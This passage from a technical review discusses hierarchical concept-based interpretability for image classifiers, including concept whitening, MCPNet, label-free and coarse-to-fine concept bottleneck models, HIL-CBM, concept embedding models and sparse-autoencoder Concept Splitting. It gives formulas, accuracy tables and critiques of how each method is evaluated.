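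On birds with 36 sub-concepts under nine parents, the new method's labelled axes had an average ROC-AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.77 for a concept bottleneck model and 0.67 for ordinary whitening in the same layer. On COCO objects, the new method scored 0.87 and the bottleneck model 0.78, but the new method's advantage over ordinary whitening largely disappeared in deep layers. The COCO parents, such as animals and food, look different enough to separate without help.

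These results need not contradict those of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, who found bottleneck models purer than whitened ones. ROC-AUC measures whether an axis ranks pictures of its own concept highest, while their purity measure also detects information the axis carries about other concepts. An axis can therefore have a high ROC-AUC and still be impure.

Adding the module usually reduced classification accuracy by less than 2%, and never by more than 5%. As in ordinary concept whitening, the alignment step changes only the rotation, so it cannot separate concepts that the rest of the network has mixed. Placing the module in deeper layers generally gave purer axes, but in some of those layers it also reduced accuracy more.

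Barton and colleagues also scored each sub-concept against its siblings only. The table shows the results for ResNet18.

| Concepts | Compared with all other concepts | Compared with siblings only |
|---|---|---|
| birds, 9 sub-concepts | 0.691 | 0.834 |
| birds, 36 sub-concepts | 0.616 | 0.865 |
| objects, 20 sub-concepts | 0.759 | 0.861 |
| objects, 38 sub-concepts | 0.758 | 0.887 |

The score rises from 0.616 to 0.865 because the restricted version leaves out pictures that belong to other parents, while the network stays the same. Suppose the "red nape" axis has activations of 0.9 and 0.6 on two red napes, 0.2 and 0.1 on two black napes, and 0.8 and 0.7 on two red throats. Among napes alone, both red ones rank above both black ones, so the ROC-AUC is 1. With the throats included, only six of the eight pairs are in the right order, and the ROC-AUC falls to 0.75. An axis that detected red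 anywhere on a bird could therefore get a perfect restricted score.

The restricted score measures performance in one realistic use, where a person already knows the picture shows a nape and wants to know its colour. But Barton and colleagues also take the increase as evidence that the partition works, which is doubtful. A large gap between the columns means that axes often confuse sub-concepts of different parents, and the partition is supposed to prevent this.

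They argue that the restricted test is not well defined for ordinary whitening, which has no subspaces. But one could still compare a "red nape" axis on pictures of napes alone in any of these models. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 0.865 is due to the partition. The paper also gives two unrestricted figures, 0.616 and 0.82, for the same network, layer and set of concepts, and does not explain the difference.

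### Prototypes at several layers

The whitening methods shape one layer at a time. *MCPNet* (Wang, Wang and Chiu, 2024) shapes several layers at once, without concept labels, and uses all of them to choose the class. It divides the channels in each chosen layer into segments, usually of 32 channels, and each segment is meant to represent one concept.

A loss based on centred kernel alignment (CKA) keeps the segments different. For each segment, some pictures produce similar outputs and others don't, and CKA measures how closely these patterns of similarity match between two segments. It is 1 when the patterns are the same up to a scaling factor, and near 0 when they are unrelated. The loss is the average CKA over all pairs of segments in a layer. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, the loss reduced this average from 0.46–0.64, depending on the layer, to less than 0.09.

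Each segment's prototype is then the main direction (first principal component) of its activation vectors across the training pictures, with stronger activations counting for more. To score a picture, the model finds the position where the segment's vector has the highest cosine similarity to the prototype, and rescales that similarity to between 0 and 1.

The scores from all layers together form the picture's profile. The model averages the profiles of each class and assigns a new picture to the class with the closest average. It measures closeness with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between distributions. It has no final layer of class weights. A second training loss moves each picture's profile towards the average of its own class and away from those of other classes.

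With ResNet50, this classifier was about as accurate as an ordinary one: 93.9% against 94.9% on the animals, 93.9% against 94.2% on 101 kinds of object, and 80.2% against 77.9% on birds. Given five pictures of each new class of animal, it reached 73.8%, while an ordinarily trained network using the same matching procedure reached 60.6%. Removing the CKA loss raised accuracy on the objects slightly, to 94.2%, but produced duplicate prototypes, so accuracy alone would not have shown that the loss was useful.

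Prototypes from early layers tend to respond to colours, and those from later layers to parts of objects. A person has to name each prototype by looking at the five pictures with the highest scores, and Wang and colleagues do not test whether these names hold for other pictures.

MCPNet does not link its levels as parents and sub-concepts. Its CKA loss compares segments only within a layer, and its classifier places the scores from all layers side by side, much as Qu and Yatskar's system counts the votes for "head" and "mouth". Later layers compute their activations from earlier ones, so a prototype for brown fur might contribute to one for a bobcat's face, but MCPNet doesn't identify or train such connections. Finding them would require tracing the weights between layers, as Olah and colleagues did for the car unit.

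## Two concept layers named in words

MCPNet's prototypes have no names until a person looks at the pictures and supplies them, but other models start with named concepts. A language model writes phrases describing each class, CLIP scores every training picture against every phrase, and the classifier learns units whose activations follow those scores. This makes the method practical for datasets with a thousand classes. Two recent models add a hierarchy, with one layer of general concepts and another of specific ones.

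### Concept sets without labels

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual method for choosing concepts in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. They asked GPT-3 for each class's most important features, the things commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. A program then deleted long phrases, near-duplicates, phrases that matched no training pictures well, and phrases too close to a class name. In a small test without these filters, the three concepts with the largest weights for "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car", which does not explain the prediction. But the filters also deleted "animal" for being too close to "dog", so they can remove parent concepts that a hierarchy would need.

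For each remaining phrase i, let pᵢ be the list of CLIP's scores for all the training pictures, and let qᵢ be the list of unit i's activations on the same pictures. After rescaling both lists to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, training maximises

sim(qᵢ, pᵢ) = (qᵢ³ · pᵢ³) / (‖qᵢ³‖ ‖pᵢ³‖)

where the cubes apply to each entry separately. Cubing gives most of the influence to strong matches. A picture three standard deviations above average enters as 27, and one half a standard deviation above average enters as 0.125. Since CLIP's scores are the only target, the units also learn CLIP's mistakes.

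On ImageNet, this produced 4,505 concept units on top of ResNet50. A sparse final layer, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class, then predicted the class with 71.95% accuracy. The original network reached 76.13%, or 74.35% with an equally sparse final layer.

Sparsity matters because the phrases alone hardly constrain the model. ResNet50 has 2,048 features, and each concept unit is a weighted sum of them. With 2,048 linearly independent concept units and unrestricted weights, the final layer could reproduce any linear classifier on the original features, whatever the phrases were. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) notes that earlier studies found that even random concepts preserve accuracy when there are nearly as many concepts as features. Without the sparsity constraint, Oikarinen and colleagues' model reached 74.09% accuracy, but its ten most important concepts accounted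 for almost none of its decision on a picture of a poodle.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether the units match their phrases by showing raters the ten pictures that most activated each unit. In 76.4% of ratings, the rater agreed that the phrase described the pictures, compared with 65.2% for ordinary ResNet50 units named by CLIP-Dissect, an automatic labelling tool. That is a modest advantage for units trained to match their phrases. The explanations depend on the list of phrases used. When GPT-3 generated the list a second time, accuracy changed by only 0.06 points, but the model explained the same pictures with partly different concepts and weights.

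*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared three designs of this type with expert labels on three datasets. The models were given the experts' own vocabulary, so any errors could not come from a poor list of phrases. The automatic labels still differed noticeably from the experts' on some tasks, and models often predicted the right class from low-quality concepts.

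### Class names that switch on details

In *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models*, Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2024) try to prevent a classifier from activating concepts that aren't visible in the image. Their example is a picture of an elephant, which may activate "tusks" whether or not the tusks are visible. The same problem probably affected the "nectary" classifier in Qu and Yatskar's system.

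Their model has two levels. The high level compares the whole picture with general concepts, which in the experiments are the names of the classes. The low level cuts the picture into 16 patches, treats each as a separate picture, and compares each one with more detailed attributes. For ImageNet, these attributes are 20 phrases per class, drawn at random from the GPT-3-generated phrases in *Language in a Bottle* (2022), which introduced LaBo.

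Each class name h has a switch zₕ, which is 1 if the name counts for this picture and 0 otherwise. The model computes the probability that the switch is on from CLIP's vector v for the picture:

P(zₕ = 1) = σ(aₕ · v)

Here aₕ is a learned vector and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The high level gives class c the score Σₕ W_ch zₕ sₕ, where W_ch is a learned weight and sₕ is the similarity between the picture and the name.

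The low level has similar switches. For attribute l of name h in patch p, the switch is zₚₕₗ, and the model computes its probability from that patch alone. The two levels meet in the formula

uₚₗ ∝ Σₕ zₕ zₚₕₗ

where uₚₗ determines whether attribute l counts in patch p. If "black swan" is on and "fire engine" is off, a patch can use "long neck" but not "ladder", unless another active name also has a ladder. The low-level score for class c is then

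maxₚ Σₗ V_cl uₚₗ sₚₗ

where sₚₗ is the similarity between the patch and the attribute, and V_cl is another learned weight. The patch that most favours a class therefore sets that class's score.

Training penalises errors at both levels, and a further term pushes switches towards off. At test time, a switch counts as on if its probability exceeds 5%. The table compares the full method with versions that have no link between the levels or no concepts at all. All use the same CLIP model.

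| Version | Birds | Scenes | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole picture, CLIP features without concepts | 81.90% | 65.80% | 79.40% |
| whole picture, class names with switches (high level) | 79.50% | 64.00% | 77.40% |
| patches, CLIP features without concepts | 47.80% | 46.00% | 62.85% |
| patches, attributes without the link | 59.62% | 42.30% | 58.20% |
| patches, attributes with the link (low level) | 73.20% | 57.10% | 78.45% |

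The link raises the patch level's accuracy on ImageNet by 20 points. Panousis and colleagues take this as a sign that the high level supplies useful context. It also means that much of the patch level's accuracy doesn't come from the patches. The switches for class names depend on the whole picture, and on ImageNet each name has its own 20 phrases, so the set of permitted phrases carries a lot of information about the class. A correct patch-level prediction is therefore weak evidence that the model recognised the class from its details.

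The switches also leave a long list of concepts. The average ImageNet picture activates 27.2% of the class names, or about 272.

For birds and scenes, Panousis and colleagues also checked the active attributes against human labels. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of attributes that are both active and truly present by the number that are active or present. On individual bird pictures, the linked model scored 17.6%, compared with 10.4% for patches without the link and 9.5% for a model that compared the same attributes with the whole picture. On scenes, the three scores were 16.8%, 15.0% and 15.7%. The link helped, at least on birds, but most of the attributes in the comparison were still either falsely active or missed. Plain accuracy on the bird pictures was misleadingly high, at 81%, because most attributes are absent from most birds and correctly leaving an attribute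 inactive counts toward accuracy.

The linked model's score on birds rose to 32.5% when the labels described the species instead of the individual picture. This would be expected if the model first recognised the species and then activated its typical attributes. The designers decide in advance, in a fixed table, which attributes each species name can activate.

Some ImageNet phrases can't describe a patch. The concepts Panousis and colleagues show for the Sussex spaniel include "average life-span 11-15 years" and "devoted to its family". CLIP still returns a similarity for such a phrase, and the classifier can use that similarity if it happens to separate the classes.

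### One layer for "dog", another for "Tibetan mastiff"

The coarse-to-fine model has two levels of concepts, but both predict the same list of classes. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also adds a second level of classes. Given a picture of a Tibetan mastiff, its model, HIL-CBM, predicts "dog" from one set of concepts and "Tibetan mastiff" from another, and shows an explanation for each. The idea comes from the finding in psychology that people usually name an object at a middle level of generality, such as "dog", before using a narrower name.

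GPT-4 groups the classes into these broader categories, unless the dataset already has them. It sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 61 categories, 200 bird species into 70, and 365 kinds of scene into nine. It then lists important features and common surroundings for the broad categories, as a language model did for the narrow classes. On ImageNet, the coarse layer has 366 concepts. The fine layer uses the concept set of Oikarinen and colleagues. Xie and colleagues leave out categories broader than "dog", since the features of "animal", such as breathing, are hard to see in a photograph.

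Training has two parts. The first trains the concept layers with the similarity measure from the label-free model, summed over both layers, plus a term for visual consistency:

L = −Σᵢ sim(qᵢ, pᵢ) + λ ‖M_coarse − M_fine‖²

Each M is a Grad-CAM heat map of the picture. Grad-CAM uses gradients to find the regions that most affect an output, which here is the sum of all activations in one concept layer. λ sets the weight of the term.

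*Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of why one might want the maps to match. An earlier classifier had separate outputs for broad and narrow classes. On one picture, the broad output relied on a bicycle and predicted "motor vehicle", while the narrow output relied on a person's headwear and correctly predicted "feather boa".

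The term in HIL-CBM is a weak remedy because it compares one map per layer rather than one per concept. Both maps can highlight the dog even if the unit for "floppy ears" responds to its tail. If the concept layers are linear, as in the label-free model, the constraint is even weaker, because the gradient of the summed activations is the same for every picture. The term then restricts only the total weight that each layer gives to each backbone channel. The experiments measured how the term affected accuracy, but not how closely the maps matched afterwards.

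The second part trains two classifiers, one on each concept layer. They first learn separately, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. A joint stage then adjusts the remaining weights, using the ordinary classification losses and the tree-path loss, which Park and colleagues introduced. It puts the scores for all fine and coarse classes into one list and applies a softmax, which turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. The target gives half the probability to the correct fine class and half to the correct coarse class. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between target and prediction, which simplifies to

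L_tree = −½ ln(p_fine · p_coarse) − ln 2

where p_fine and p_coarse are the probabilities of the two correct classes. It reaches zero when both equal one half.

The formula for this loss doesn't include the class tree, although Xie and colleagues describe the loss as directly penalising predictions that violate the tree. Suppose that, for a Tibetan mastiff, the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.45, "Tibetan mastiff" 0.05 and one other fine class 0.5. The loss is 1.20 whether that other class is a border collie, which agrees with "dog", or a Siamese cat, which doesn't. The loss encourages agreement only by rewarding correct answers at both levels, but this can still be effective. In *Hierarchy-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025), adding it to a CLIP model reduced the share of bird pictures with inconsistent predictions by 14.4 percentage points, while the share with every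 level correct rose by 21.8 points.

### Where the extra accuracy comes from

HIL-CBM is more accurate than the flat label-free model on all four datasets Xie and colleagues tested. The table shows fine-class accuracy on ImageNet for models built on ResNet50.

| Model | Final layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, no concepts | dense | 76.13% |
| ResNet50, no concepts | sparse | 74.35% |
| flat label-free model | sparse | 71.95% |
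| flat label-free model, as many concepts as HIL-CBM | sparse | 72.09% |
| HIL-CBM | sparse | 75.54% |
| HIL-CBM | dense | 75.18% |

The fourth row is a control for the number of concepts, since HIL-CBM has more than the flat model. Giving the flat model as many concepts as HIL-CBM raised its accuracy by only 0.14 points, so Xie and colleagues attribute the rest of HIL-CBM's gain to the hierarchy.

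Their ablations, in which they removed parts of the training, suggest another possibility.

| Training | ImageNet, coarse | ImageNet, fine | Birds, fine | Scenes, fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither consistency loss | 75.55% | 72.03% | 73.90% | 45.41% |
| visual only | 77.62% | 72.74% | 74.80% | 44.09% |
| tree-path only | 78.43% | 74.90% | 74.75% | 46.35% |
| both | 81.50% | 75.54% | 75.35% | 47.59% |

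Without either loss, HIL-CBM does about as well as the flat model on ImageNet and slightly worse on birds, as one might expect of two separately trained bottlenecks. It is still 1.7 points ahead on scenes and 3.7 points ahead on CIFAR-100, which neither loss can explain. Most of the improvement on ImageNet comes from adding the tree-path loss, but removing that loss also removed the joint stage, in which the classifiers train further without the sparsity penalty. That penalty sets some weights to zero and shrinks the rest, so training the remaining weights without it could raise accuracy even if there were no coarse classes. Xie and colleagues do not report a flat model with the same extra stage, which would test this. When they varied the weight of the tree-path loss, the smallest value they tried worked best on ImageNet, which is consistent with the extra training mattering more than the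 tree.

A flat model trained on where each concept appears can also come close to HIL-CBM's accuracy. In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) drew a red circle around each of 49 positions in a picture, which makes CLIP concentrate on that area. They then trained every unit in a single concept layer to produce a map that matched the resulting scores. With ResNet50 and a sparse final layer, this model reached 75.32% on ImageNet, 0.22 points below HIL-CBM. It was one point behind on birds and 0.9 points behind on scenes.

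With a vision transformer as the backbone, HIL-CBM reached 79.43% on ImageNet, compared with 78.45% for the patch level of the coarse-to-fine model.

### What the raters compared

Xie and colleagues added the second layer mainly to make explanations easier to follow, rather than to improve accuracy. They showed 50 people the explanations that HIL-CBM and the flat label-free model gave for 35 ImageNet pictures. Raters scored how well each explanation helped them understand why the model chose the class, on a scale from 1 to 5. HIL-CBM averaged 3.39 and the flat model 2.85. About half of the ratings for HIL-CBM were 4 or 5, compared with a third for the flat model. On whether the explanations were accurate, HIL-CBM averaged 3.38 and the flat model 2.84.

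People clearly preferred HIL-CBM's explanations, but it is unclear why. These explanations contain a familiar category and a second list of concepts, so people may just have liked having more information. Adding the word "dog" to the flat model's explanation would have been a useful comparison.

Ratings like these also measure whether an explanation sounds reasonable, and an explanation can sound reasonable without describing the model's computation. In Oikarinen and colleagues' study, raters had no clear preference between the explanations of the sparse and dense label-free models, although the top five concepts often accounted for 60–70% of a decision in the sparse model and only a few per cent in the dense one. Neither study asked people to use the explanations to predict or correct the model's answers. Bogani and colleagues found that concept bottlenecks helped with this kind of task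 only under certain conditions.

### Two predictions that need not agree

Even after joint training, HIL-CBM's two predictions agree with the class tree on only 84.40% of ImageNet pictures. For the other 15.6%, the model may predict both "cat" and "golden retriever" for the same picture. Joint training raised agreement from 80.75% on ImageNet, and from 87.51% to 89.64% on birds. Part of the increase may come from better accuracy, since two classifiers that are right more often also agree more often.

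The coarse prediction is also a less reliable guide to the coarse class than the fine prediction is, even though the model is designed to recognise the coarse class first. On ImageNet, the coarse classifier is right 81.50% of the time, while the fine prediction belongs to the correct coarse category 87.77% of the time. To tell whether a picture shows a dog, it would be more reliable to look up the parent category of the predicted breed than to use the coarse prediction.

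Both concept layers in HIL-CBM read the same backbone features, and neither receives input from the other. If a user sets every fine concept of the Tibetan mastiff to zero, the coarse activations and the prediction "dog" stay the same. Changing the coarse concepts likewise has no effect on the predicted breed. The losses link the layers during training, but at test time they are two separate, flat bottlenecks. The tree connects only the classes, so no fine concept has a parent concept in the coarse layer. In the coarse-to-fine model, by contrast, turning off a class name can turn off its attributes, though the attributes never help to compute the name.

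The missing connection matters when a person tries to correct a mistake. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, the coarse prediction is right but the model mistakes a bell tower for a church, partly because the concept "a bell" supports "church". They fix this by lowering the weight from "a bell" to "church" and raising the weight from "a bell" to "bell tower". The user can see from the hierarchy which level contains the error, but the repair is the same as in a flat model. The repair also applies to every later picture. When Oikarinen and colleagues made five such edits to their ImageNet model, 38 predictions on the validation pictures became right and 17 became wrong.

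In another example, the coarse and fine predictions are both wrong. The user corrects the coarse class, and a mask then removes all fine classes outside it. The model now gives the right answer with its fine weights unchanged. A single correction can rule out hundreds of alternatives, which is an advantage over a flat list of classes. But the mask relies on the class tree and the user's correction, not on the concept layers, so it could be added to any classifier whose classes have known parents.

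Wang and Paschke build the tree into the prediction. They cluster the classes by their average CLIP vectors and give each branching point its own small set of phrases. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities of the branches that lead to it, multiplied by a learned correction for that class. Each class therefore depends mainly on the concepts along its own path, and phrases about vehicle doors are unlikely to help identify a cat. They report that accuracy matches that of flat bottlenecks with the same number of concepts. But the model compares the phrases at every branching point with the same CLIP vector of the whole picture, so here too it does not compute any concept from its sub-concepts.

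## Discovering sub-concepts from coarse labels

In the models above, a language model usually writes the narrow concepts before training, without access to the pictures. Hill and colleagues instead look for narrow concepts inside a network that has learned only broad ones. Suppose every training picture is labeled for whether it contains vegetables, but none is labeled for whether it contains onions. Their method, Concept Splitting, searches the network's representation of vegetables for narrower patterns and turns these into new labels. A second, hierarchical model then learns from both sets of labels.

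This can only work if the network records more about the vegetables than whether they are present. An ordinary concept bottleneck represents each concept with a single number, so Hill and colleagues start from a design that uses a vector for each concept.

### A positive and a negative vector

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced this design to recover the accuracy that bottleneck models lose when the list of concepts is incomplete. Adding unlabelled units to the bottleneck restored the accuracy, but correcting the labelled concepts then hardly improved predictions. A concept embedding model (CEM) instead represents each concept with several numbers.

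For each concept, two small layers turn the backbone's features into a positive vector c⁺, which represents the concept as present, and a negative vector c⁻, which represents it as absent. A scoring function shared by all concepts computes the probability p that the concept is present from these two vectors. The concept embedding is then the mixture

c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

The model joins the embeddings of all concepts into one long list, and a linear layer predicts the class from that list. Training uses the same kind of joint loss as a concept bottleneck model.

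A user corrects a concept by changing p. Raising it from 0.1 to 1, for example, changes the embedding from 0.1c⁺ + 0.9c⁻ to c⁺. To make the model respond well to such corrections, training randomly replaces p with the true label a quarter of the time.

Only p has a name, but the final layer receives the vector, whose coordinates are unnamed. Suppose two pictures both have p = 1 for "contains vegetables", but c⁺ is (2, 0) for a picture of onions and (0, 2) for a picture of potatoes. If the final layer's weights for "chilli" are (1, −1), the vegetable concept raises the chilli score by 2 for the onions and lowers it by 2 for the potatoes. The user would see the same explanation for both pictures.

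One of Hill and colleagues' datasets shows how much the vectors can add to the concept labels. It has 48 classes of simple drawings, defined by the shape, its colour and the background colour. The concept labels record only whether the shape is a polygon and whether each colour is light or dark. These labels allow at most eight combinations, so if the classes are equally common, a classifier given only the true concept labels could classify at most 17% of pictures correctly, whereas the CEM reached 89%.

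Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had already seen signs of finer structure. When they plotted the embeddings for "has white wings", birds with and without white wings formed two groups, each containing smaller clusters. They also trained a CEM on 28 bird attributes and used a linear classifier to predict the attributes they had left out from its embeddings. The classifier got 94.3% of these right, compared with 91.8% when it used a bottleneck with unlabelled units.

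However, the small clusters mostly contained birds of the same species, and species is what the model was trained to predict. A pattern inside a concept's vectors may therefore reflect a class rather than a narrower concept.

### Sparse autoencoders

To find patterns in the vectors, Hill and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This small network rewrites a vector x as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and then tries to reconstruct x from them:

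f = A(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and A sets most entries to zero. Each column of W₂ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². The dictionary has more features than x has coordinates, so concepts that overlap in x could each have their own feature.

SAEs differ mainly in how they keep f sparse. Hill and colleagues use the version from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024). It keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n vectors and sets the rest to zero, so a complicated picture can use more features than a simple one. After training, a feature counts as active if its activation exceeds a fixed threshold, which is the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over many batches.

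SAEs are trained to reconstruct their inputs accurately, which does not guarantee meaningful features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four types of SAE, including BatchTopK, recovered only 7–9% of the features, although their reconstructions explained 71% of the variance. On activations from language models, SAEs with some parts frozen at random values scored 0.87 on an automatic test of interpretability, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. Readable-looking features are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the network uses.

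### From features to labels

Concept Splitting starts with a trained CEM. For each training picture, it stores the embedding of "contains vegetables" and the predicted probability p that the concept is present. It then divides the embeddings into those with p above 0.5, where the positive vector dominates the mixture, and the rest, where the negative vector does.

The method trains a separate SAE on each set. Features found where the parent is present become candidates for positive sub-concepts, such as "contains onions", and those found where it is absent become candidates for negative sub-concepts, such as "is a circle" for the parent "is a polygon".

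Each feature then gives every training picture a new label. For a feature found among the vegetable pictures, the label is "yes" if the feature is active and "no" if it is inactive or if the CEM predicted no vegetables. Errors in predicting the parent concept carry over, so a picture of onions gets a "no" for onions if the CEM missed the vegetables. Finally, a person looks at the pictures with the highest activations and decides what, if anything, they have in common.

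Hill and colleagues used the default settings of Bussmann and colleagues' code, which gave each SAE 12,288 features, with an average of 32 active per picture. Each concept embedding has only 16 numbers, and 16 suitable directions can reconstruct any such vector exactly, so allowing an average of 32 active features barely enforces sparsity.

Each feature is active when a weighted sum of the 16 numbers exceeds a threshold, so it divides the embeddings with a single flat cut. With thousands of features, one will probably match almost any property that the embedding encodes in a simple way. This helps the search, but the result then depends heavily on how someone chooses among the features.

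Hill and colleagues also tried clustering, which assigns each picture to exactly one sub-concept. Clustering did better than the SAE on birds (an average ROC-AUC of 0.90 against 0.85) and slightly worse on kitchens (0.86 against 0.88). This may be because a bird's wing usually has one main colour, while a kitchen can contain both onions and carrots. The comparison is not exact because the clustering version used embeddings from two backbones and a different rule for matching clusters to concepts.

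### The hierarchical model

The second model is a hierarchical concept embedding model (HiCEM). A module for the positive sub-concepts uses the parent's preliminary positive vector to compute a vector uⱼ for each sub-concept j, and a shared scoring function gives its probability pⱼ. The parent's final positive vector is

c⁺ = Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ

The module also estimates the parent's probability from its most likely sub-concept:

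p⁺ = Σⱼ wⱼpⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(200pⱼ) / Σₖ exp(200pₖ)

The factor of 200 gives nearly all the weight to the largest pⱼ. If onions have a probability of 0.9 and carrots 0.8, p⁺ is 0.9 to many decimal places. Unlike a plain maximum, this formula is smooth, which makes training easier.

A second module does the same for the negative sub-concepts and produces c⁻ and p⁻. The parent's probability is the average of the two estimates:

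p = ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

If the most likely positive sub-concept has a probability of 0.9 and the most likely negative one 0.2, the parent's probability is ½(0.9 + (1 − 0.2)) = 0.85. The parent's embedding is 0.85c⁺ + 0.15c⁻. If a parent has no sub-concepts on one side, the model scores the preliminary vector on that side directly.

An incomplete list of sub-concepts can make the parent's probability too low. Suppose the list has no entry for courgettes, and a picture shows a courgette and no other vegetable. If p⁺ and p⁻ are both 0.1, as they should be, the parent's probability is only 0.5. Training can raise it by making another unit, such as "contains onions", respond to courgettes, but this conflicts with that unit's label.

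The formulas also determine what happens when a user corrects a sub-concept. If the user marks onions as present, the model sets the onion probability to 1 and the probabilities of the other positive sub-concepts to 0. It also marks the parent as present, so the parent's embedding becomes the onion vector. If the user marks a sub-concept as absent, the model sets only that probability to 0. The invented example below has two positive sub-concepts and a p⁻ of 0.8.

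| Situation | Onions | Carrots | Contains vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|
| before any correction | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| user marks onions as present | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| user marks carrots as absent | 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 |

The hierarchy therefore affects the computation, unlike in HIL-CBM. However, confirming the sub-concept "onions" also removes "carrots", even if the picture shows both. This rule suits sub-concepts that exclude one another, such as the digits 0 to 9, but SAE features can be active together, and many recipes contain several vegetables.

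### How well the discovered concepts match held-out labels

Hill and colleagues created PseudoKitchens, a set of 12,000 realistic computer-generated pictures, to test the method with exact labels. Each picture shows the ingredients of one of ten recipes in a kitchen with other objects, and the classifier has to name the recipe. The software varies the layout, lighting and camera angle, and records which pixels belong to each ingredient. The researchers gave the initial CEM labels for groups such as fruit and vegetables, but held out the labels for members such as apples and onions.

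Hill and colleagues also used existing datasets. For birds, the CEM learned whether parts were light or dark, and the held-out labels gave each part's actual colour. For animals, a broad label such as "patterned" covered spots, stripes and patches.

The control in the table is a HiCEM with the same structure and parent labels but no sub-concept labels. Hill and colleagues matched its sub-concept units to the held-out concepts after training. The scores are average ROC-AUCs for the sub-concepts.

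| Model | Drawings | Birds | Animals | Kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| label-free bottleneck model | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | – |
| HiCEM without splitting (control) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| CEM with splitting | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| HiCEM with splitting | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Splitting clearly helped on animals and kitchens but only a little on birds. It also raised the score on a digit-addition task. The CEM in the third row has the parents and discovered sub-concepts without a hierarchy, and it scores the same as the HiCEM. The improvement therefore comes from the new labels, and the hierarchy did not make the sub-concepts easier to recognise.

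A sub-concept unit can also score well by detecting its parent concept. Only four of the ten recipes in PseudoKitchens contain vegetables, and three of these always include onions. If all ingredients were visible and, as the description suggests, the score covers the whole test set, a unit that perfectly detected vegetables in general would have a ROC-AUC of 0.93 for "contains onions". It would rank every picture with onions above all pictures of the six recipes without vegetables, and tie only with pictures of chips, the fourth vegetable recipe. Scoring sub-concepts only on pictures that contain the parent, as Barton and colleagues did with sibling concepts, would remove this advantage.

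Even that test could be misleading here. Chips contain potatoes and no onions, while the other three recipes with vegetables (vegetable pasta, risotto and chilli) all contain onions. Among pictures with vegetables, a feature that distinguished chips from the other three would match the onion label almost perfectly without detecting onions. The CEM's vectors probably encode this feature, because the model learned to predict the recipe.

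### What selection does to the scores

Hill and colleagues matched each held-out concept with whichever feature discovered under its parent had the highest ROC-AUC, provided that the score was above 0.7. They left unmatched features out of the evaluation and the HiCEM's training.

The averages therefore exclude features that matched no held-out concept, which could be meaningless or could represent something the dataset has no label for. They also exclude held-out concepts that no feature matched, so those concepts do not lower the averages. Suppose features match six of ten held-out concepts and average 0.85. If features for the other four would have scored 0.70, the average for all ten would be 0.79.

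The selection also used the fine labels that the method is supposed to make unnecessary. Someone without those labels would have to look through thousands of features and judge which ones mean something. The reported scores come from new pictures, so the matches are unlikely to be coincidences. The scores show that suitable features exist among the candidates, but not whether a person could find them without the labels.

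The control does not account for this selection because it has only as many sub-concept units as the final HiCEM, whereas Concept Splitting can choose from thousands of features. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found that larger dictionaries raise the matching score simply by offering more candidates. They address this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

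Klotz and colleagues also created pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or striped belly, and checked whether the matched features changed accordingly. A larger dictionary could worsen this response even while improving the matching score. They recommend moderately sized dictionaries. They also let several features together represent one concept, because an SAE may split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies. Hill and colleagues' rule allows only one feature per held-out concept, so it would miss a concept spread over several.

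### Accuracy and corrections

Replacing a CEM with a HiCEM never lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points on these datasets. All the models in the table use the same CLIP backbone.

| Model | Drawings | Birds | Animals | Kitchens | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no concepts | 89% | 80% | 98% | 67% | 77% |
| concept bottleneck model | 78% | 65% | 97% | 66% | 77% |
| CEM | 89% | 76% | 98% | 66% | 79% |
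| CEM with splitting | 87% | 79% | 98% | 66% | – |
| HiCEM with splitting | 87% | 74% | 98% | 65% | 78% |

The hierarchy reduced accuracy on birds, where the HiCEM was five points less accurate than the CEM with the same discovered sub-concepts. A likely reason is that information about a parent concept has to pass through the few sub-concepts that remained after matching.

In return, correcting discovered sub-concepts improved accuracy on images of birds and kitchens more in the HiCEM than in the CEM with splitting. Correcting some sub-concepts had no effect or slightly reduced accuracy. In the control, where the units had no sub-concept labels, corrections could worsen predictions. Correcting the original broad concepts worked equally well in both kinds of model.

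These corrections came from the held-out labels. Hill and colleagues did not test whether people could make them reliably, or whether having more concepts to correct would be a burden.

### Asking people about ImageNet

ImageNet has no held-out concept labels, so Hill and colleagues asked people to judge the discovered sub-concepts. They trained the CEM on 55 broad concepts, such as "plant", "tool" and "vehicle", which they obtained automatically by looking up each class in WordNet, a database of word meanings.

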